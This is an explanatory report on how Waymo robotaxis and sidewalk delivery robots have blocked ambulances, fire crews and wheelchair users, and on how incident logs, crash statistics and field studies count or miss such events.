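Waymo reported 1,593 stops during the blackout, between noon and 11 p.m., among the 829 cars that drove in the affected area at some point. That is just under two stops per car on average, though some cars may have had none and others several. News reports and officials have often treated the number of stops as a number of cars, describing more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the summary of the March hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both do this. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, got it right after a Waymo spokesperson told it that just over 800 cars had entered the area.

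Under the state commission's definition, a stop counted only if the car stood still for at least two minutes and couldn't proceed without outside help. The 1,593 stops therefore lasted at least 53 hours in total. Waymo objects that the count includes cars held up by heavy traffic or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. Both objections are reasonable. Neither this count nor the state's quarterly count of remote assistance stops measures how many people the cars blocked.

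Waymo also pointed out that over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove itself away. That figure doesn't show whether a car was stopped for three minutes or forty. The company has kept the lengths and locations of individual stops confidential, so the city can't compare them with its ambulance routes.

People had to retrieve the remaining cars in person. Waymo's spokesperson told KQED that roadside crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62, and that first responders had moved two. The city found at least four incidents in which first responders recorded moving a car, and it thinks the true number is higher because crews have more urgent work than paperwork during an emergency.

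In January 2026 Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and it had already changed its software to reduce confirmation requests during an outage. But at the March hearing Cooper, speaking for Waymo, took "full responsibility" for the communication failures and called the delay in contacting the city "unacceptable". The crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but a patient at Natoma and 7th was still left waiting.

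### A shooting in Austin: March 1, 2026

The day before that hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin, Texas. At 1:58 a.m. on Sunday, March 1, someone called 911 about a shooting near Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street downtown. The gunman killed three people and injured 15. The Waymo was on its way to pick up a passenger nearby.

According to the company's account in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, the car then found the road ahead blocked, began a U-turn, and "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared during the turn. Emergency medical services commander Roger Patterson later put this at around 2:06 a.m., about eight minutes after the 911 call. Drivers normally yield to an ambulance by pulling over and stopping, but this car stopped partway through its turn, across the middle of Nueces Street, and blocked the road.

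A Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to find another route. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* describes a bystander's video in which the car edges forward as a police cruiser pulls up behind it. An officer got out and talked to the company through the car's speaker, then got in and drove the car into a parking garage. The Texas Tribune determined from the video that the officer did this within two minutes of arriving.

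*Incident 1543* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, states that the officer contacted Waymo through the speaker, "after which the vehicle moved into a parking garage." Readers would probably conclude that Waymo moved the car remotely, but the remote service didn't clear the road, and a police officer had to leave other work at a mass shooting to do it.

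A few minutes later, firefighters set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. They found four or five Waymo cars stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances lining up behind them. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes described the scene on April 29 at a joint meeting of two city council committees, which The Austin Chronicle covered. Police and firefighters signaled by hand for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, for the cars to continue south, but the cars did not move until responders reached Waymo's remote assistance.

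Captain Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for the ambulance service, said that the blockage on Nueces Street had briefly interfered with one ambulance's access, "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations." There is no good reason to doubt this, since a mass shooting draws many ambulances and others could reach the first patients while one found a way around. A lone ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest would have no such backup. The assurance also concerned the car on Nueces Street, and the Chronicle reports none about the ambulances held up at Guadalupe.

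Austin had a system that should have kept all these cars away. When a major emergency begins, the city's dispatch computer automatically emails the companies, which are expected to set up an exclusion zone, or emergency geofence, of 1,000 feet for one hour, according to City of Austin slides. The city relied on the companies to cooperate because Texas bars its cities from regulating driverless cars. Patterson told the council members that the zone on March 1 was "significantly smaller" than 1,000 feet, and city staff said it was also slow to appear.

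The car in the video was about a block and a half from Buford's, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. Streets in downtown Austin are roughly 350 feet apart, so the car was about 500 feet from the bar, well inside the expected zone. If Waymo had set up the full zone within a few minutes of the first call, its system could have declined the pickup or moved it to a street farther away, and the car would have had no reason to be on Nueces Street.

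Holmes also told the meeting about a fire in October 2025. A Waymo car entered the scene, backed over a hose line and got stuck when the line filled with pressurized water. Holmes said this compromised firefighters' tactics and safety. More than two and a half years earlier, police in San Francisco had stood in front of a Waymo car to keep it off a pressurized hose. The software had changed a great deal in between. Two incidents can't show whether such errors had become rarer per mile, but Waymo had evidently not eliminated them.

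The council members had invited Waymo to answer questions, but nobody from the company came, Texas Public Radio reported in *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). Waymo told the Chronicle that it had already answered the city's questions and given officials a detailed, confidential overview of the event, including lessons learned and planned improvements. That may have been more useful to the fire department than a public hearing, but because the overview was confidential, Waymo's explanation for the cars at Guadalupe isn't public.

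Robotaxis have a strong safety argument. Adie Tomer, a transportation researcher at the Brookings Institution think tank, told The Texas Tribune that their fatality rate was already much lower than human drivers'. Waymo claims its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in San Francisco. Fewer bad crashes also mean fewer calls for ambulances. But these figures don't include the harm done when a car delays an ambulance without hitting anything.

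### How a stop becomes a blockage

Most of these blockages happen because the cars stop when their software can't determine how to proceed, they don't reliably follow an officer's directions, they depend on remote agents who can be overwhelmed, or the messages meant to keep them away take effect too late.

Driverless cars stop by default, even around emergency vehicles. A veteran San Francisco firefighter told Mission Local in 2023 that the cars react to lights and sirens by stopping in the middle of the road. On Nueces Street, a human driver halfway through a U-turn would probably have finished the turn or backed up toward the curb, even if that meant an awkward maneuver near pedestrians. To do the same, the software would have to weigh the risk of standing still against the risk of moving.

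To follow an officer's directions, the software has to detect a person, recognize that the person has authority over traffic, work out what the gesture means and let it override the traffic signal. It can fail at any of these steps. A company has good reason to be careful with the last, since otherwise anyone in a reflective vest could send a car through a red light. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the April meeting that the cars were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers" and that officers had noticed the problem since July 2023.

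That doesn't fully explain what happened at Sixth and Guadalupe. The light changed several times while officers waved the cars on, so it should have been green at some point, and cars that were only following the signal would have gone. Something else must have stopped them, perhaps pedestrians, the emergency vehicles or the conflict between the light and the people waving. At the same meeting, officials showed a video of another Waymo that had frozen because of foot traffic near the shooting. A car that also recognized the hand signals would at least have had a reason to move.

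In November 2026, *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) described a video of a Waymo in San Francisco trying to pass police cars as if they were ordinary slow traffic. The police were performing a traffic break, in which they use their own vehicles to hold back the traffic behind them. A human driver would take the police cars as an order to stay back.

When neither the software nor the officer can get a car moving, the crew has to reach the company. According to SFMTA, firefighters in San Francisco usually approach the car and try hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's representative can't move the car remotely, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it. The fastest remedy, having a firefighter drive the car, is therefore the last one tried. Letting officers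 drive the cars at all was an improvement, and one Austin transportation advocate said it had not been possible four years earlier. But it takes a trained person away from the emergency each time.

Remote agents are also a weak backup in a large emergency, because whatever confuses one car is likely to confuse many others at once. According to SFCTA's summary, Waymo said a surge in requests from its cars during the San Francisco blackout also slowed answers on the first responder hotline. Agents can also give wrong answers. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 because an agent had wrongly told it that it could.

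A geofence would avoid most of this, but only if it takes effect before the cars arrive. On Grant Avenue, San Francisco sent its message in the same minute that it dispatched the fire crews. Eleven minutes later, dispatchers were on the phone about a Waymo car blocking the street. The city could hardly have sent the message sooner, so the delay came afterward. At the March hearing, the city's fire and emergency management departments asked Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software, but Cooper would not commit to it. Even an instant geofence would not solve the problem of a car already inside the zone, which has to leave through streets that crews are trying to use.

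These failures tend to follow one another. For example, a car that a geofence should have diverted doesn't follow an officer's gestures, stops, and waits for help from an agent who is busy with other cars. Fixing any one of these failures would prevent some blockages. But if a car doesn't recognize an emergency scene, of these fixes only a working geofence would keep it from driving onto a hose.

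In its July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described driverless cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a trend of recent months but named no company and gave no figures, so outsiders can't check whether incidents were increasing faster than the number of cars. Three days later, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that the city's first responders were still complaining of blocked routes.

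The letter also rejected a common defense: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" San Francisco's fire department alone receives about 507 calls on an average day, so a fleet of several hundred cars spread across the city is likely to come near some of these scenes every day.

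## What incident logs count and what they leave out

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission asked how many times driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco. The city replied that it didn't know, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose the number. It had reports of almost 600 incidents since driverless service began, and thought these were probably a fraction of the real total. Although the question was about stops, the city's slides label these events only as incidents, so some of the cars may have been moving.

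Public logs depend on someone noticing an incident, deciding that it fits a definition and reporting it. A total can therefore rise because reporting has become easier, even if the machines cause no more incidents.

### The San Francisco fire department's reports

Firefighters first reported their trouble with driverless cars on forms titled "Unusual Occurrence". In June 2023 the department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports, according to Mission Local (2023), which counted 55 by August 8. Forbes later obtained a larger set through an open-records request. *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, reports at least 68 episodes in that set.

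The department's broad categories cover cars that obstruct a crew on its way to an emergency or block a fire station, cars that hit or nearly hit people and equipment, and cars that drive into an operation or behave unpredictably near one. The department sets no minimum for delay or damage, so a car that kept an engine in its station for more than eight minutes counts the same as one that drove unpredictably near a crew. This makes the total hard to interpret, but it also lets firefighters record delays that involved no physical contact.

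The reports can be wrong. After a city bus fatally struck a pedestrian in August 2023, a fire department memo stated that stalled Cruise cars had blocked two lanes and delayed the ambulance. Cruise showed the publication Understanding AI footage of the cars in a single lane, with other traffic squeezing past. The department later said that its chief had not attributed the death to the cars. Still, one of the cars had stood at the scene for more than six minutes, so the department did have a real problem to report.

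### One report per 1,600 car-days

The 55 reports work out to roughly one per 1,600 car-days, where a car-day is one car out for one day. Kerr's radio story for NPR, *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*, gives the period as six months and the number of self-driving cars on the city's streets as nearly 500 a day. Multiplying 180 days by 500 cars gives 90,000 car-days, and dividing by 55 gives one report per 1,636. At that rate, a fleet of 500 would produce a report about every three days.

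This estimate is weak, and most corrections would raise it. Some of the 500 cars had safety drivers, who could have driven out of the way. If half the cars had them, and all the reports concerned cars without them, the rate for cars without safety drivers doubles to one per 820 car-days. Crews were also busy fighting fires and surely didn't report every incident. But some of the incidents they did report were fairly harmless.

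The incident rate also depends on the period chosen. About 15 of the reports date from before May. The other 40 or so cover a hundred days, or one report per 1,250 car-days. The fire chief told a hearing that five incidents had happened in the previous week, or one per 700 car-days. Some of the rise may be due to the new form, which has the right name on it.

Understanding AI instead divided the number of incidents by distance driven. Cruise and Waymo had driven more than 4 million miles in the city that year, so, using a rounded figure of 60 incidents, it calculated fewer than one incident per 60,000 miles. Counting all 68 incidents would make the rate about one per 59,000 miles.

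The useful figure would be the share of driverless cars' encounters with emergency crews that go wrong. Car-days and miles include driving too far from any crew to block a fire engine. At the department's current average of 507 calls a day, six months would bring about 91,000 calls, so 55 reports would be about one for every 1,700 calls. But most of those calls had no driverless car nearby, so the chance of trouble when a car was near a crew must have been higher. Only the companies have the location data to work out how much higher.

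The logs also lack a comparison with human drivers. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that people commonly get in the way of ambulances, but fire departments have no form for recording this. The article guessed that driverless cars were the bigger nuisance. That seems likely, since people seldom freeze for minutes at a time, but the logs can't confirm it.

### Austin's dashboard and the officers who drove

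Austin's log covers far more than fire scenes. Transportation staff compile it from reports by other city departments and calls to 311, the city's non-emergency service line. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page states that nobody validates the reports, that they may not capture every event, and that staff exclude anything posted only on social media.

By late April 2026 the dashboard listed 248 incidents since 2023, according to The Austin Chronicle. They include collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police directions. Not all of them were dangerous. In March, Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reported 172 Waymo incidents since July 2024. The city had classed 33.7% of those, or about 58, as safety issues.

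Complaints on Austin's dashboard have become more frequent. Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) found 73 in the first 17 months, 53 of them about Cruise and 19 about Waymo. Fire and police officials made 31 of the 73. The next 175 took about the same length of time, so the rate rose from roughly four a month to more than ten. During the second period, Waymo began carrying Uber's customers in Austin and other companies started running cars there. The dashboard doesn't give the number of miles or cars for each month, so it doesn't show whether a typical car was causing more trouble or less.

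Other city records include incidents the dashboard was not designed to count. Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, reported $9,325 in parking fines, with 64 violations in tow-away zones and one in a disabled space. The disabled-space ticket is a rare official record of a driverless car occupying a space reserved for disabled people, and it exists because parking officers already had an offense to cite. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reported 99 emergency calls about sleeping riders during Waymo's first nine months in the city. Dispatchers may have to treat such a call as a possible heart attack, so it can tie up a crew even though the car has blocked nobody.

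TechCrunch, a technology news site, used public records to count only emergencies in which a first responder had to take control of a Waymo car. It found at least six through March 2026, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. In June an officer moved another Waymo that was blocking the road to a gas explosion, bringing the count to seven. That is certainly too low, since San Francisco found at least four such incidents in the December 2025 blackout alone. The count also leaves out any car that blocked a crew and then drove off by itself.

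### A handful of robot incidents in Chicago

No agency reports on delivery robots the way fire departments report on driverless cars. In Chicago, the companies report their own incidents to the city. Serve and Coco recorded a handful of safety incidents in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. If a handful means five, that is about one per 6,000 miles.

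Some of those incidents harmed the robots. City records include a Coco robot recovered from a canal and three Serve robots that ended up flipped over. The article also describes a man who tripped over a Serve robot and said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot, but Serve's representative said he had walked away with no visible marks. The company later processed a claim for him.

The Chicago petition, by contrast, has a thousand or more incident entries. Nobody has verified them, they cover a different period, and people who sign a petition already have a grievance. Even so, a gap between five and a thousand is hard to explain by exaggeration alone. Most of it probably comes from what each side counts. Someone who has to step into the road because of a robot would call that an incident, but a rule about injuries doesn't count it.

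### Why a blocked wheelchair user leaves no entry

A log of injuries and damage would not include a wheelchair user who waited in the street behind a robot and was unhurt, however close the traffic came. In West Hollywood, such a log might have recorded that Mark Chaney's scooter hit a robot, but it would not have recorded how the robot swerved and kept him from getting past.

Federal crash reporting has the same gap. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires companies to report crashes that involve their automated cars. It defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Companies must report within five days if a vehicle strikes a "vulnerable road user", a category that explicitly includes people in wheelchairs. They must also report crashes between others if their cars contributed. So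 if a driverless car blocked a curb ramp and left a wheelchair user stuck in the road, the company would have to report it if another driver hit that person, but not if the driver braked in time.

The order covers only vehicles made primarily for public roads, which appears to exclude sidewalk robots. For cars, the California Assembly Transportation Committee cites 927 crashes reported under the order in a twelve-month period. The 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco would not count as a crash, because the Waymo in the ambulance's way didn't hit anything.

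In September 2023, Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin asked NHTSA to collect data on blocked lanes, interference with emergency crews and cars that staff had to retrieve, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023). Waymo replied that it already went beyond the reporting rules, and Cruise replied that it followed them. Both replies could be true, since the rules didn't require any of this data. The 2025 order still doesn't require it, although it allows NHTSA to consider other information.

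California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, set September 30, 2026 as the deadline for commercial services to file their first quarterly reports on "vehicle immobilizations." California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, limits the term to stops in an active travel lane where someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely.

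In the San Francisco blackout, that condition would have cut the count from Waymo's 1,593 reported stops to the 64 cars that people had to retrieve or move, a fall of about 96%. A 2024 California bill that did not become law would have used time instead, with a threshold of no more than three minutes. Under the draft rule, the Waymo that a police officer drove off Nueces Street in Austin would count, but the cars that held up a line of ambulances at Guadalupe Street probably would not if they drove themselves away once remote assistance answered.

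California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* has a field for how long each car was immobilized. It also has codes for blocking emergency vehicles or a responder station, stopping on rail tracks, interfering with an active emergency, and incidents involving several vehicles. A car stopped across a crosswalk or at the foot of a curb ramp would go under "other", and the report would show that it blocked a wheelchair user only if the company mentioned this in the written description.

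The table applies each log's definition to two events in which nobody is hurt.

| Log | Car blocks an ambulance, then drives away after remote advice | Machine stops on a curb ramp and a wheelchair user waits in the street |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco fire reports | Yes, if the crew writes it up | No |
| Austin dashboard | Yes, if someone reports it | Only for a car, and only if someone reports it |
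| Federal crash reports | No | No |
| California immobilization reports (draft wording) | No | Only for a car in a travel lane that someone has to move |
| Chicago injury reports | Not applicable, robots only | No |

Austin's approach comes closest to recording incidents in which a wheelchair user is blocked, because anyone can file a complaint about anything. It is also the least reliable for calculating a rate.

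### How a good crash record fits with blocked streets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about three crashes instead of 58. It puts the reduction at 82% for crashes with any injury, and at 94% for serious crashes in San Francisco.

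Waymo compares its federally reported crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers, weighted toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure, assuming that 32% of them are never reported to police. This adjustment helps Waymo only slightly, since its rate of these crashes would still be about 74% lower than the human rate without it.

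*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, reached a similar result. The researchers took 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that weren't really crashes on public roads, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police. Counting only crashes that met that test, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. The judgment is subjective, and the data end before most of Waymo's recent growth, but the difference is too large for either problem to explain.

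The crash statistics don't conflict with the fire department's reports, because they measure different events. A car that stops in uncertain situations will hit fewer people but may also block more fire engines. The crash statistics include such a stop only if someone runs into the car. There are faint signs of this in the data. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

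Driverless cars can have fewer injury crashes and still often get in the way of fire crews. As a rough estimate, Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles. At San Francisco's 2023 rate, the same distance would bring up to 17 fire department reports, most of them about delays or close calls. That rate is three years old and includes Cruise, so it shouldn't be used to judge Waymo's performance today. Even if it still held, most people would probably accept these delays in return for fewer injury crashes, provided that few of the delays affected patients who needed help urgently. But there is no obvious reason they should have to, since cars can avoid crashes at intersections without blocking fire stations.

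Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, a benefit disabled pedestrians share, although it doesn't show wheelchair users separately. Sidewalk robots have no similar record of reducing crashes to weigh against the people they block, because they mostly travel where there were already no cars. After one of its robots broke a bus shelter in March 2026, Coco said it was the first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries. That figure doesn't show how many people had to wait for a robot to move.

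In August 2026 a Waymo spokesperson said that the company's rate of "edge cases", the industry's term for unusual situations, was falling as it expanded, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). That may well be right, but with a fleet more than five times as large as in early 2025, the number of blocked streets would more than double even if the rate fell by half. The article gives no figure for the rate, and it can't be calculated from the crash data Waymo publishes.

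## Field observation on sidewalks and at crosswalks

Field observers see encounters that nobody would report, such as a pedestrian stepping around a stopped robot. Field studies can therefore show who usually gives way, which incident logs cannot. But most of these studies cover only a few hours or days at a few places, and they include hardly any disabled people.

### Who gives way on the sidewalk

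Delivery robot companies design their robots to yield to pedestrians. Observers have mostly seen pedestrians yield to the robots.

*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes two weeks that researchers spent walking beside delivery robots in two areas of Seoul. In a business district, people walked fast and hardly anyone looked at the ground, so the knee-high robots often came close to hitting someone or swerved at the last moment. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), which appears to draw on the same fieldwork, describes a slower, more residential district where families, cyclists and older adults were often curious about the robots. A company that ran its pilot only in the residential district could accurately report a friendly reception, but that finding might not apply to the business district.

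In the fall of 2021, graduate students at San José State University watched robots made by Kiwibot for twelve hours, nine in downtown San José and three in a shopping mall. They followed at a distance to avoid affecting how people behaved, and tallied close calls, people's reactions and the times a robot moved around someone. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that the robots stopped often and started again seemingly at random. People would stop too, look at the face on the robot's screen, and then walk around it or change direction. Robots moved around people far less often.

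The students tallied almost 40% of the events in the mall, where they spent a quarter of the observation time. Events were therefore about twice as frequent per hour there as on downtown's wide, uncrowded sidewalks. In both places, though, it was mostly the people who moved.

The robots never hit a person or an object in twelve hours of observation. This fits the companies' claim that their machines avoid collisions, but twelve hours is too short to show how rare collisions are. In October 2025 a delivery robot and a cyclist collided in a Jersey City bike lane, and the cyclist had a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource center.

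*Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces, finds a similar pattern in earlier research from Europe, the United States and South Korea. In these studies, people repeatedly do the "accommodation work" of clearing space for robots and adapting to their movements. Getting through a crowd this way doesn't show that a robot can deal with someone who can't move over.

Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, combined observation with street interviews during a pilot in Pittsburgh. They saw robots occasionally distract or obstruct people on the sidewalk, and passersby help robots that couldn't move. Howell, Steckler and Larco, in *Piloting Sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose*, report that the pilots in all four places came from a single partnership with Kiwibot. The Pittsburgh and San José studies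 agree, but they probably describe much the same machine.

### Where robots get stuck

In nine hours of the San José observations, robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, and bystanders rescued them every time. Construction workers went out of their way to free one caught in wires on their site. Alexander saw this help as a possible danger, because people might follow a robot onto light rail tracks.

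If a stuck robot depends on bystanders, one of them has to be able to bend down and lift it. A wheelchair user who meets one on an empty street may therefore have to wait for somebody else. Robots presumably now get stuck much less often than once an hour, since companies run thousands of them and have one supervisor watch several machines.

Robots sometimes get stuck where wheelchair users most need to pass. In Seoul, some stalled at sidewalk ramps, and others couldn't cross the street because the signal cycle was too short for their speed. In July 2026, NJDOT BPRC photographed a delivery robot in Jersey City that had stopped at a curb cut because an illegally parked car was in the way. The driver was mainly at fault, since the car would have blocked a wheelchair user too. But robots and wheelchairs need the same ramps. If a car leaves just enough room for a wheelchair and a robot's software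 classifies the gap as too narrow, the waiting robot may block the remaining space.

### Near misses on a campus

The best-known count of close calls comes from Northern Arizona University, where researcher Steve Gehrke worked on a study that filmed people and Starship's six-wheeled robots on campus. METRANS, a transportation research center, lists a plan for cameras at five busy locations during morning, midday and evening mealtimes. In the magazine Policy Options in January 2025, Canadian researchers MacGregor and Young reported that the study found 40 dangerous near misses and 60 moderately risky interactions between robots and pedestrians in five days in 2021. The robots were at fault in most cases.

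*Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists* (2023) measures risk by post-encroachment time, the time between one traveler leaving a spot and another arriving at it. If a cyclist rides over a point one second after a robot clears it, the post-encroachment time is one second, and a small delay to the robot could have caused a crash. Traffic engineers use such measures because near misses are far more common than collisions, so a few days of video provide enough of them to analyze.

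Post-encroachment time is a poor measure of blocking, however. Suppose a robot sits on a curb ramp for a minute while a wheelchair user waits in the street. The robot then drives off, and the wheelchair user reaches the ramp five seconds later. The post-encroachment time is five seconds, a comfortable margin, regardless of the minute spent in the street. If the wheelchair user gives up and goes another way, they never reach the ramp, so there is no post-encroachment time to measure. A study could fix this by also recording how long people wait and whether they turn back.

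In an interview with an Arizona radio program, Gehrke suggested that the choice of robot routes could do a lot to limit conflicts, according to Fronteras Desk's *NAU study looks at the relationship between delivery robots and other sidewalk*. Choosing wide routes would also reduce blocking, but a company that simply moves its robots from crowded paths to quiet ones may send them down narrower sidewalks.

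### Trouble that people filmed

Online videos can catch unusual events that a researcher would have to wait months to see. For *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) searched TikTok in November 2022 for delivery robots combined with the words "lost" or "why". They found 612 videos and kept 117 after removing duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes, heavily edited clips and videos in other languages. In 89 of these, poor communication by the robot could have caused confusion or a worse problem.

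The researchers sorted those 89 into five types of problem: robots that couldn't handle an obstacle or a curb, robots that stopped or turned abruptly, confusion over whose turn it was at intersections, conflicts at close quarters, and robots that broke rules or conventions. One robot in the last group drove through police tape into a crime scene.

In one of the close-quarters videos, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way around a robot, while a man got past by stepping into the roadway, which the woman may not have been able to do. One commenter asked, "Can she not give way?" Mark Chaney's video from West Hollywood showed a similar conflict three years later.

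The intersection videos also help explain why robots linger at the curb. Yu and colleagues found that the robots often yielded to everyone else and waited until no vehicles were on the road. At one crossing, three of five drivers stopped for a robot that showed no sign of moving. At another, the light turned green and a pedestrian asked the robot, "Are you waiting for me to move?" A robot that waits for an empty road may wait a long time on a busy street, and if it waits on or beside the ramp, it obstructs wheelchair users.

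The search terms were bound to favor robots that looked lost, so the videos can't show how often any of this happens.

### Why so few disabled people appear

Alexander doesn't describe any disabled people among those the San José students watched, but Yu and colleagues describe the woman on the scooter. The Arizona study counted pedestrians and bicyclists, so it presumably would have counted a wheelchair user as a pedestrian. The Seoul and Pittsburgh researchers aimed to describe kinds of encounters. Their descriptions are useful but don't show what share of encounters involved disabled people.

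Even a large sample may contain few members of a small group. The Utah study *Pedestrian Safety and Traffic Operations Around Near-Side Versus Far-Side Transit Stops* (2024) reuses observations of 2,611 pedestrian crossings from an earlier safety project. Only 40 of them, or 1.5%, were by children, although children are a much larger share of the population. At that rate, a study of 100 crossings would have about a one-in-five chance of including no children.

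Wheelchair users may be even rarer. If, hypothetically, one passerby in 200 used a wheelchair or a mobility scooter, a study of 300 robot encounters would include none of them about 22% of the time. If only one in ten of these users' encounters happened where the sidewalk was too narrow to pass, the study would include no such encounter 86% of the time. MacGregor and Young make the same criticism more generally, saying that most studies have relied on small field observations that can't capture exceptional situations.

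Good results from a short field study don't show that a robot is safe for wheelchair users. Even if a robot would block every wheelchair user it met on a narrow path, a study could record 300 encounters without a problem because the robot never met one there.

### CNN's search of public records

Nobody has published a comparable field study of driverless cars near wheelchair users, so much of the evidence on these cars comes from journalists. In June, CNN (2026) broadcast an investigation based on records of some 1,200 incidents involving Waymo's cars. Its reporters went through calls for service, police reports and city council meetings, and found hundreds of cases in which the cars seemed unable to handle everyday situations. One car drove on the wrong side of the road in Austin, and another drove onto light rail tracks in Phoenix with a passenger inside.

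*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes CNN's longer written report, which also drew on lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. San Francisco residents had reported close calls between cars and pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Maxwell doesn't say how many wheelchair users were involved or what happened to them. The complaints are still worth following up, because most of the other evidence on disabled pedestrians is about machines that blocked their way rather than cars that came too close.

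Waymo replied that it completes more than half a million rides a week and that the incidents are a tiny fraction of the total. If all 1,200 had happened in a single year of rides at that pace, there would have been about one for every 22,000 rides. That rate supports Waymo's point about its passengers but is less reassuring for pedestrians, who encounter the cars without riding in them and may not complain when one cuts them off. CNN pointed out that federal and state rules don't require Waymo to fully track near misses. Arizona lawmakers proposed making companies report them, but the bill failed, according to Maxwell.

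Waymo told CNN that its cars may stop when a situation is uncertain, and that they can reject a maneuver suggested by a remote agent. A person stuck behind a stopped car can't tell whether it is waiting for a suggestion or has rejected one. Half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and the company doesn't require them to have a US driver's license.

San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, objected that first responders were becoming the cars' "default roadside assistance". Waymo said it had cut the number of emergency calls it makes by more than 50% in the previous month. Both statements can be true, because a firefighter who finds a stalled car in the way has to move it whether or not Waymo has called.

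### Do the cars stop for someone at a crosswalk?

In December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for The Washington Post, tested whether Waymo's cars would stop at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He took one step off the curb and waited. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes him as finding that the cars stopped about three times in ten over more than 20 tries. He tried it in heavy and light traffic, with a second person, and with one foot out, but only darting into the street reliably made a car stop.

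Within a week, Fowler also filmed more than a dozen cars failing to yield. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes him as saying that cars failed to yield even while he stood on a small median halfway across. The speed limit there was 35 miles an hour.

If the cars stopped for Fowler six times in 20, the true rate at that crosswalk could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Even 54% is poor for a marked crosswalk. But this was only one crosswalk, and Fowler acknowledged that the cars behaved differently elsewhere. Some of his friends found them too careful on quiet streets.

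Waymo didn't dispute that its cars had driven past. It said they look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and consider the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars beside it weren't yielding. Waymo's *Pedestrian Safety Month* describes the same approach more favorably, as anticipating what a pedestrian is likely to do next. The company admitted no violation but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement".

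Waymo's rule about adjacent cars has a valid safety rationale. If one car stops and the car in the next lane doesn't, a pedestrian may walk out from in front of the first and be hit by the second. Phil Koopman, who studies driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Waymo's cars should stop anyway, and conspicuously, because that might encourage other drivers to stop too. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever their software predicts.

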